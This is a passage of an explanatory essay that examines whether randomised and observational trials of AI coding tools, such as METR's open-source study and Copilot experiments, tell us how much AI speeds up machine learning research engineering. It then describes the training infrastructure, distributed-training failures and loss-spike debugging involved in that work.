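# How well developer productivity trials represent machine learning research engineering

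## What developer trials measure and when a result carries over

Several research groups have run experiments in which software developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without, to measure how much time the tools save. People who follow AI progress often take the results as evidence about a much smaller group, the engineers who build and train frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day). Those engineers write software too, but they also set up experiments on models, wait for them to finish and interpret the results, which most software developers don't spend their days doing. Anyone who applies a result from ordinary developers to machine learning engineers therefore needs to explain why it carries over.

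### Why the pace of machine learning engineers matters

In machine learning, a program fits a model to data instead of following rules written by a person. One round of fitting, called a training run, can last from minutes to months. Machine learning research engineering is the work of building, running, debugging and analysing the experiments and training runs used to improve models.

The speed of machine learning research engineering is of interest because of a possible feedback loop. If AI tools help engineers improve models sooner, the improved models make better tools, and the next round goes faster again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine the strongest version of this loop, in which years of progress take months or less. They also list frictions that could slow it. Each advance tends to take more research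 effort than the last, computing power and data for experiments are limited, some tasks may resist automation, and a long training run takes its time however quickly the engineers work. Experts disagree about whether AI assistance could dramatically speed up progress in the coming decade, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, studies the loop to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. The link it considers most uncertain is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress, the discovery of better methods for building models. An experiment can measure one part of that link, the time an engineer saves by using AI.

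### Why researchers turn to trials

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Such evidence is easier to collect than trial results, but it does not show whether engineers work faster. An engineer who no longer types the code may spend just as long describing what it should do and checking the output.

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, show what an AI system can do by itself. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that nobody knows how directly benchmark scores translate into productivity once people have to fit the tool into real work, and that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, leaving out parts of research such as choosing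 which idea to test.

A company can also ask its staff how much AI helps them. These self-reports require each person to imagine how long the past month's work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged its staff survey to be little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had doubts about the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

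A trial replaces the estimate with a measured difference. METR (2026) calls developer productivity "an important input to AI R&D acceleration" and plans to study it further for that reason.

### How a randomised trial produces a time ratio

A developer who has fixed a bug with AI already knows the solution, so a second attempt without AI would not be a fair comparison. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing the tasks on which AI is allowed, or the people who may use it. With enough tasks, random assignment spreads the hard and easy ones about evenly across the two groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in average time to AI. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) explains for medical trials that such comparisons hold only for averages. Likewise, a developer trial cannot show how much AI would have changed the time for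 one particular bug.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers listed the tasks they meant to do before a simulated coin flip assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The developers then did the work and recorded their hours. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Experiments that count output afterwards lack this protection. With AI, a developer may write longer code that does nothing more, or split one change into several pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review), and either habit raises the count without any extra work.

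When a trial marks a task "AI allowed," developers may still do it by hand if they think that will go better. The trial therefore measures the effect of having AI available to people who use it as they see fit, which can differ from the effect of using AI on every task.

Researchers can also randomise by person, so that each participant works either with or without AI throughout. METR has compared this design with randomising by task. When tasks are randomised, developers may withhold those they would hate to do without AI. Randomising by person reduces that problem but worsens another, because people who dislike working without AI may refuse to take part. Both problems are selection effects, which are biases that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Randomising by person also makes a real effect harder to detect.

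The result of such a trial comes down to one number, the time ratio:

time ratio = average completion time with AI allowed ÷ average completion time without AI

AI saves time when the time ratio is below 1 and adds time when it is above 1, as can happen when checking and repairing its output takes longer than writing the code by hand. If tasks average 100 minutes without AI and 70 minutes with it, the time ratio is 0.7. The tasks take 30% less time, and the developer works 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. This is a 43% gain in speed, though it is easy to mistake the 30% saving of time for a 30% gain in speed. Becker and colleagues report the time ratio minus one, as a percentage change in completion time.

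The time ratio divides the average task time with AI by the average without it, so long tasks count for more than they do in an average of the ratios for single tasks. If AI cuts eight one-hour tasks to half an hour each and makes no difference to one eight-hour task, the average of the nine ratios is 0.56. But the total time falls only from 16 hours to 12, so the time ratio is 0.75.

### Carrying a result to other work

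A trial has internal validity if AI really caused the difference found among the people and tasks in the trial. It has external validity if the result also holds for other people and tasks. Good randomisation does much to secure internal validity but does nothing for external validity. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers with experience of running trials on AI assistance, and in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* they list typical ways for external validity to fail. The participants may differ from the people a decision concerns, users may grow more skilled as the technology changes, and the baseline, meaning what people can do without the AI under study, may shift.

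Medicine has long faced the same problem. If a blood-pressure drug cuts the risk of stroke by the same proportion in mild and severe cases, the trial's risk ratio holds for any mix of the two, even at a hospital with mostly severe cases. If the proportions differ, the overall ratio depends on the mix. Colnet and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to estimate the effect within each group of patients and then average those effects using weights that fit the new population.

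The same step works for tasks. Divide an engineer's work into kinds, and for each kind write down its share of the engineer's time without AI and its own time ratio. Then:

overall time ratio = (share of kind 1 × ratio of kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × ratio of kind 2) + … for every kind

If a kind of task took 10 hours without AI and has a ratio of 0.7, it now takes 7 hours. Adding up the new hours for all kinds of task and dividing by the old total gives the reweighting formula above. The shares have to be shares of time before AI. Weighting by the number of tasks would repeat the mistake of averaging the nine ratios, and weighting by shares of time measured after AI would give too little weight to the tasks that AI has shortened most. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) proves the corresponding rule for medical risks, where the weights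 come from the outcomes patients would have had without treatment.

The formula is plain arithmetic, but using it to carry a trial result from one setting to another takes three assumptions.

The kinds of work must be the same in both settings. "Debugging" may cover both a web page that crashes at once and a training run that ends, days later, in a slightly worse model. A researcher who groups these together applies the trial's ratio for debugging to work the trial never included. Dividing the work into finer kinds reduces this risk but leaves more kinds for which no trial has a ratio.

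For a result to carry over, the ratio within a kind of work must not depend on who does it. A developer who has known a codebase for years may gain less from AI than a newcomer, and someone experienced with AI tools may gain more than a beginner. The AI systems must also be comparable, because a ratio measured with one year's tools reflects the effect of those tools.

The last assumption is that AI does not change which tasks people do. METR (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI halves the time for each pull request but does not speed up the documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now writes eight pull requests a day. AI cuts the time for the original day's tasks from eight hours to six, a ratio of 0.75, and the time for the new day's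 tasks from twelve hours to eight, a ratio of 0.67.

The reweighting formula uses the old list, and the reciprocal of its result is what *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls "uplift on old tasks". The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions that include people dividing their time sensibly, the gain in the value of the work is at least this figure and at most the figure from the new list. The figure from the new list can greatly overstate the gain, because it counts all the time saved on work that people may value little. For example, someone may use AI to build in minutes an application that would once have taken months, but that they never wanted enough to spend even a day on.

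### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the kind of coding found in trials takes up 30% of a machine learning engineer's time, and that a sound trial measures a time ratio of 0.7 for it. No trial has covered the other 70%, where the ratio might be as low as 0.4 if AI helps a lot or as high as 1.1 if AI slows the engineer down.

The overall ratio is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49 at the favourable end and 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.98 at the unfavourable end.

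| Time ratio in the untested work | Overall time ratio | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 2.04 times |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.43 times |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.10 times |
| 1.1 | 0.98 | 1.02 times |

The same trial result is therefore compatible with an engineer who works twice as fast and with one who has gained almost nothing. A better trial of coding would hardly narrow the possibilities. If the coding ratio were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the overall ratio would change by only 0.03, whereas uncertainty about the untested work lets it vary by 0.49. The untested work matters more because it is the larger part of the job and the part we know least about.

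The row in which AI leaves the untested work unchanged matches a lower bound that Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives for a person whom AI speeds up on only part of the job. If that part takes a share s of the person's time and AI makes it β times as fast, total output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ β), provided the person allocates time rationally. With s at 0.3 and β at 1.43, the lower bound is 1.10. The upper bound is β, which an engineer would reach only by being able to drop everything else and write code all day with no loss. That seems unlikely in a job where the code exists to run experiments.

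In the example, the trial's 0.7 is right for the whole job only if the untested work also averages 0.7. People disagree about the corresponding figure in the real case. Some think machine learning research engineering is similar enough to other software development that the trial results roughly apply. Some think the trials overstate the gain, because AI helps less with slow experiments and unclear results than with the well-defined coding tasks that trials tend to use. Others think the trials understate it, because they leave out many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

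## The tasks developers were given in the trials

Which of these views is most accurate depends on how the tasks in the trials compare with the work of machine learning engineers. Researchers have used three kinds of task. In some trials, every participant does the same exercise, which the researchers wrote for the trial. In company studies, developers work on their usual tickets (work items whose goals their teams have already settled) while researchers count what they produce. METR's early-2025 trial used open-source issues, which are bug reports, feature requests and other work items on public code projects. Several of these studies predate 2025 and their AI tools are now outdated, but newer studies still use much the same kinds of task.

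### Set exercises

The earliest of the well-known trials took place in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests lines of code and whole functions as the programmer types. They hired 95 freelancers through Upwork, gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random, and asked all 95 to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript.

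An HTTP server is a program that responds to a browser's request for a web page. Participants wrote a toy version that did not use a network. It took a request as a string of text and had to return the correct reply, also as text: the file's contents if the file existed, the code 404 if it did not, and other codes for malformed requests or requests of the wrong type. The instructions were about 30 lines long and gave the exact form of the replies. The only existing code was a skeleton file, so this was a greenfield exercise, a small program written from scratch for an experiment.

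Each participant got a private copy of the starting files, including twelve automatic tests that they could read but not alter. The clock ran from when the copy was created until the participant first submitted code that passed all twelve tests. Pay depended on speed, with $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the survey that followed. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a time ratio of 0.44. Peng and colleagues describe this as 55.8% faster, but that figure is the reduction in time, and the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval for the time saved of 21% to 89%. The averages also leave out everyone who did not finish, and nobody assessed the code beyond the twelve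 tests. Becker and colleagues later objected that the exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models learn from, which may make the AI look more helpful than it usually is.

Two years later, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google started from this exercise and looked for a task closer to what the company's own engineers do (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They recruited 96 full-time Google engineers who knew C++ and had been at the company for at least a year. Each received an existing code change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that takes messages from an invented product and records them in Google's internal storage.

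Besides writing code, the engineers had to find their way around unfamiliar files, look up Google's standards for such a service, and update the build files, data structures and tests to match. But the instructions specified the server and the message format, and the task counted as complete when all the tests passed. After a pilot with eight engineers, the researchers expected the task to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

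Half of the engineers could use three AI features in their usual editor. One completed code as they typed, another adjusted code they had pasted in, and the third suggested an edit in response to a request in plain English. Engineers with these features averaged 96 minutes, about 16% less than the 114 minutes averaged by those without them. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and earlier use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that the features reduced the time by about 21%. The interval around that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is compatible with no effect. Individual times ranged from 4 minutes to four and a half hours, and in a group of 96 that much variation can hide or exaggerate a modest effect.

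Copilot cut task time by 56% in one trial, and Google's tools cut it by 21% in the other. Paradis and colleagues think the difference is mainly due to the participants, since freelancers on Upwork have more varied experience than Google engineers. That may be right, but the trials also differed in the tool, the programming language and the amount of existing code, so comparing them can't separate these causes. Each trial also used a single task. Recruiting more participants would narrow the confidence interval for that task but wouldn't show how the effect varies between tasks. Such a trial therefore provides only one ratio for the reweighting formula, and it covers one narrow kind of work.

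### Company tickets

Researchers can avoid artificial exercises by randomising access to the tool and leaving developers' normal work unchanged. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three such experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran them between September 2022 and December 2023 to help decide whether to adopt Copilot, which was then still an autocomplete tool. Microsoft and Accenture randomised which developers could use it, while the manufacturer eventually gave it to everyone but randomised when they got it.

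The Microsoft developers went on designing, building and testing the company's products, with no tasks assigned for the trial. The researchers counted pull requests per week and did not record how long any piece of work took. They justify this measure by arguing that a company's customs keep the size of its pull requests fairly stable over time, even if one company's pull requests are larger than another's.

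Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The interval is wide for such a large sample partly because few developers took up the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the control group got access soon afterwards. The researchers therefore had to scale up a small difference between the groups to estimate the effect on developers who used the tool. The interval is also wide because developers complete pull requests irregularly. They completed at least one in only 37% of recorded weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture.

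Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, studied programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that introduced its own coding model, CodeFuse, in September 2023. The study's full title includes the word "experiment", but the tool was not assigned at random. The researchers matched people who used CodeFuse with comparable people in teams that had not heard about it. Gambacorta calls this a quasi-experiment in a slide presentation, which lists 335 users and 884 non-users. Matching can balance characteristics researchers know about, but people who take up a new tool may also be keener or have work better suited to it.

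The Ant Group trial measured productivity in lines of code, which rose by 55% in the group with CodeFuse. Finextra's *BIS field study show AI use can boost productivity among programmers* reports that the model wrote about a third of the additional code, and that the gains were statistically significant mainly among junior staff. Lines of code are an awkward measure for a tool that generates code, because its output adds directly to the count.

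Two studies from 2026 cover more recent tools. Both are observational, meaning that developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests "AI-created".

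The average number of pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but that rise also reflects other changes at the company. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that output rose by a factor of 1.46. Some of their alternative methods give smaller estimates, one of which is not statistically significant. The company paid for AI without limits and had many new projects, so the researchers regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

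In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analyzed data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The comparison covers autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a whole assignment unattended. They then measured the change in output at successive stages of making software.

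| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

### Why counts of output are hard to read

The table describes one group of developers using one set of tools, yet the apparent effect ranges from 30% to more than 1,600%, so any estimate of how much faster they work depends on which row is used. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. AI can write code very quickly, but people still have to review it, fit it into the product and decide when a version is ready, so the extra code piles up at the steps that AI has not sped up. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across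 four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. It is hard to believe that anyone became 17 times as productive, as the top row would suggest, although releases are an imperfect measure too, since one release can contain far more than another.

A public target like the one He and colleagues studied gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. At that company, however, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than the overall count. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers probably weren't just gaming the target, but the researchers could not tell how much the additional code accomplished.

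When one developer merges more changes, colleagues can also spend more time reviewing them. Reviewers at the company each received about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review grew to cover 84%. The company's rate of reversed changes did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, although hidden defects can take longer to appear. A measure that credits the author for each merged change does not count the reviewer's extra work.

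Even if the unit of output were stable, converting a change in the count into a time ratio would require further assumptions. The 26% increase in pull requests that Cui and colleagues found corresponds to a time ratio of 1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79 if each pull request takes as much work as before and developers spend the same number of hours on them. If AI makes coding more attractive and developers shift hours to it from other duties, the count rises without any time being saved on any task. The count also includes tasks that developers take on only because AI is available, but the reweighting formula requires ratios for the original list of tasks.

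### Open-source issues

To study real tasks without the difficulties of counting output, Becker and colleagues timed developers on work from the developers' own projects. The 16 developers in the trial, which METR ran from February to June 2025, knew this work extremely well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and about ten years of history, and they included the main compiler for the programming language Haskell and a few projects used in machine learning.

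One issue from the trial concerned stdlib, a collection of JavaScript functions. The developer had to fix a function for splitting text into sentences, which treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer had forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

The 246 issues took two hours on average, partly because Becker and colleagues asked developers to contribute issues of at most two hours, or to split longer ones. The written instructions were looser, calling for tasks under four hours and ideally no more than two. About half of the issues had no entry on the project's public list, but all were work the developers wanted to do anyway.

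On issues with AI allowed, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. Most chose Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When developers were satisfied with a change, they submitted a pull request, another contributor usually reviewed it, and they made any corrections the reviewer wanted. METR paid them $150 an hour regardless of speed. A bonus for finishing quickly, like the one in the HTTP server exercise, might have tempted them to lower their standards or split the work into smaller pieces.

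For each issue, developers reported how long they worked before review and how long they spent on corrections afterward, counting only active time. If someone waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on changes, the second figure was 20 minutes. This is a sensible way to measure a developer's labour, but it gives little information about how soon a finished change became available. The self-reported times seem reliable, since screen recordings produced nearly the same result for the issues that had them.

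Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The simple difference between the two averages was larger, at 34%, but the issues randomly assigned to AI were also slightly harder by the developers' own earlier forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. The result is reasonable evidence of a slowdown in this group but gives only a rough idea of its size. The interval became somewhat wider when the researchers allowed for chance in the selection of developers as well as issues.

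In the trial by Becker and colleagues, where AI slowed developers down, the developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The freelancers who wrote the HTTP server instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured saving was 56%. People can misjudge their own speed in either direction, so it is difficult to correct a self-report by simply marking it down.

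The researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 issues to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that this evidence is speculative, because dividing a sample of this size into subgroups makes each group very small.

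Two of the explanations concern what the developers already knew. AI slowed them down more on issues where they rated themselves as experienced, and they said it helped most on unfamiliar tasks. One developer using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Much of what the developers knew was also not written down. A maintainer may remember that an odd-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it, and explaining every such detail to a model takes a lot of work.

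The size and complexity of the projects also seem to have mattered. Developers said the AI edited unrelated parts of the code, and they then had to find and undo those edits. In a study at their own company, He and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

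The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and when AI was allowed they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The remaining explanation, their excessive optimism about how much the AI was helping, is probably why they kept using a tool that slowed them down when they were free to stop. Their judgement was still somewhat informative, since AI did not slow them down on the issues where they expected the largest savings.

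Better models could change how reliable the output is, and METR has since run another trial with newer tools. How well developers know the code and how old it is depend on who does the work and where. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in code the developer does not know.

According to the paper's appendix on unrepresentative tasks, developers considered the issues normal for their projects but shorter than usual. One said, "It was the same set of tasks, but sampled from the small end." The trial also left out their other work, such as reviewing pull requests and discussing designs. Developers abandoned 24 issues, 11 of them because they proved too hard, so the results exclude some of the most difficult work on the original lists.

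Short, well-defined tasks may be easier for AI, but experts can also finish them quickly alone, which leaves less time to save. Becker and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the slowdown would have been worse on messier work, and they list the selection of tasks among ten factors whose effect they could not determine.

### What the three kinds of task have in common

In all of these studies, someone had usually set the goal before work began. The HTTP server came with a written specification and the Google exercise with detailed instructions. Open-source issues are less exact, and some of METR's developers said they did more than planned when AI made it easy, but each issue was still a bug to fix or a feature to add. Cui and colleagues did not inspect individual tickets, but they chose to study software development partly because companies define and track its tasks closely.

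The tasks were also short. The set exercises and the METR issues mostly took between one and three hours. No one measured how long the company tickets took, but the developers in the study by He and colleagues were producing about one and a half pull requests per active day before the doubling, which suggests that many tickets took a few hours at most.

Developers could find out quickly whether they had succeeded. In the set exercises, they knew as soon as they ran the tests. METR's developers and the company teams had reviewers, who are slower and apply a broader standard, but a review rarely led to much more work. In the METR trial, corrections after review averaged 9 minutes without AI and 15 minutes with it.

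The product was code in every trial. METR's form let developers label an issue as exploration, as well as bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). But they were still expected to finish with a pull request, and the company studies counted only pull requests, commits or lines of code. A developer who spent a day establishing that a planned change was a bad idea would have had nothing to submit.

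## What machine learning research engineers do

Machine learning research engineers aim to learn which changes improve a model, so a day spent establishing that a planned change is a bad idea can be productive. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. The interviewees described a cycle of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A bug or an odd result in one experiment starts a smaller cycle of guesses and tests within it. Anthropic divides the work into engineering, which includes infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

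Four kinds of work are useful to compare with the trials: experiment infrastructure, distributed training, debugging training runs, and exploratory analysis. One engineer may do all four in a week. Experiment infrastructure is the code that launches, tracks, restarts and compares many training runs. Distributed training splits one run over many processors that must communicate and stay synchronized. Exploratory analysis means examining data or results before the question is fixed.

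### Experiment infrastructure

On a shared cluster, a training run begins as a job in a queue, and a scheduling program starts the job when enough GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation) are free. The run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and anything else needed to continue. If the job stops, someone has to launch a new one from the latest checkpoint.

According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), staff training the Salamandra language models had to queue a new job by hand whenever an error stopped the run. The model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needed 49 days of effective training, so there were many nights when a stopped run could sit idle until morning. Staff fixed this by making jobs depend on one another, so that the next starts when the last one ends.

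An engineer setting this up might chain the jobs in an hour, then spend the rest of the week on cases where simply restarting doesn't work. If a bug stopped the run, every new job will crash at the same line. If a machine failed while saving, the newest checkpoint is incomplete, and the script has to detect this and load the previous one. The program that feeds text to the model must also resume exactly where the checkpoint left off. If it starts again from the beginning, the model trains twice on the same text. This is a silent failure, an error that makes the results worse without stopping the program or raising a warning. To check for it, the engineer trains a small model twice with identical settings, kills one run halfway, restarts it and compares the results. If they match, the script is ready for a real run.

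Larger companies have the same problem at a larger scale. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude went through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work usually takes two to three days.

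Apart from its scale, this is fairly ordinary software work. Someone can state the goal in advance, other people will rely on the code, and a small run exposes most mistakes within minutes. Some teams have little of this code, though. One of Owen's interviewees tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet and looked up how to submit them in the scheduler's documentation.

### Distributed training

A large model would take far too long to train on one GPU and usually would not fit, so engineers split the work across many. In the simplest method, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, the examples used for one update. Each group computes a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and all make the same update, completing one step. Engineers may also have to divide the model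 within a group, by layers or within a layer, which requires more communication during each step.

Every GPU normally has to finish a step before the next can begin, so one broken chip can stop thousands of working ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how often this happened to Meta's Llama 3, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) gives figures for K2, an open model. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), covers BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B, whose engineers published their logbook. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), gives the estimate for the largest cluster.

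| Run | GPUs | Reported trouble |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week |
| K2 | 480 | Hardware problems almost every week |
| OPT-175B | 992 | More than 40 interruptions in two weeks |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 466 interruptions in 54 days |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | A failure every 18 minutes |

The rows do not all count the same thing, and size is not the only influence on how often interruptions occur. Per GPU, OPT-175B was interrupted more than five times as often as Llama 3.

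Even the Llama 3 figures are easy to misread. Of the 466 interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to about one every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is the rate for all 466 interruptions, including planned ones.

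Most interruptions do not take up an engineer's day. Over the 54 days, Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times because software handled everything else, and the run spent more than 90% of its time training. The K2 team kept four spare machines so it could swap one in after a failure and relaunch from the last checkpoint. Most of the human work goes into writing such automation and dealing with the failures it cannot handle.

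One common task is diagnosing a run that has stopped making progress without an error message. Each GPU is waiting for the others, so they all show the same symptom. Wan and colleagues note that the standard communication software reports a problem only after 30 or 60 minutes. One such hang took their engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

Salpekar and colleagues built a tool for this situation. It finds the exchange of data that is holding up all the others, then looks there for a GPU that never joined or that joined and stalled. If a run has only slowed down, the likely cause is the GPU that spends the least time in these exchanges, because the others arrive earlier and wait for it. The engineers then remove the faulty server and restart from a checkpoint. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

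Replacing a server does not fix a hang caused by faulty code. In one month, among ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, infrastructure caused 21 hangs and the engineers' own code caused 5.

Other distributed training tasks are closer to research projects. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that recovering from a failure took about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left only 44% of the time for training. They redesigned the system so that healthy groups keep training while a broken one recovers, which raised the share to 80%. But the amount of data then varied from step to step, which might have harmed the model. They tested for harm on 256 GPUs and extrapolated. They did time recovery at full scale, but without the repeat runs they wanted, because such experiments use so many resources.

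### A jump in the loss

Debugging a training run can be harder still, because the program may keep running while the model gets worse. In a hypothetical example with realistic figures, a company is training a language model for 60 days on 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU costs $2 an hour, so the cluster costs $20,000 an hour. Each step takes 20 seconds, and the run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps.

Engineers follow the run mainly through its loss, the error that training tries to minimise. For a language model, this is usually

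loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

where "word" is loosely used, since models work with fragments of words. On day 30 the loss is about 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or 13.5%. Within a few steps it rises to 2.5, a typical probability of 8.2%.

ByteDance's monitoring system reacts when the loss or the size of the gradient rises fivefold. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that the fault is already damaging the run by then. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.5 doesn't crash the run and is much too small to trigger such an alarm by itself, so somebody has to watch the loss curve.

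The engineer on duty may do nothing at first, because some jumps in the loss go away on their own. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of failures in training clusters, counts a jump as a "loss spike" only if the loss does not recover over a certain period. Here the engineer waits half an hour, which costs $10,000, and the loss stays at 2.5. There are now five main possible causes to check.

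When the training loss jumps, the batches just before the jump may contain damaged text, such as a file full of repeated characters. The engineer can look up the documents in those batches and read a sample. A stronger test is to return to a checkpoint from before the jump and train again without those batches. If the loss stays down, the data are a likely cause, but far from a certain one, because a batch may do harm only when the model is in a particular state.

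To save time and memory, GPUs keep most numbers in 16 bits or fewer. Very large values can exceed the format's range, and very small ones can be rounded to zero. To check for such errors, an engineer can compute the gradient for one batch in both the usual format and a more precise one, then compare the results. This can reveal a precision problem, but it may miss one that builds up over thousands of steps.

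Some chips occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Because all the copies of a model share their gradients during training, one wrong value can spread to every copy in a single step, and its origin is then hard to trace. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of Llama 3's unplanned interruptions to this corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was training.

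In Meta's later run on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to multiple days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model had jumped by more than ten million. To find such servers, the team had each server run the same training steps on the same data, with every source of harmless variation switched off. A server whose result differed from the rest was faulty. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that malfunctioned intermittently, and only with certain types of data.

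The learning rate determines how far the model's parameters move at each training step. If it is too high, an update can overshoot and make the model worse. The engineer can go back to a checkpoint and continue with a lower rate, but this tends to stabilize training whatever caused the instability, so the engineer can't conclude from a recovery that the original rate was too high.

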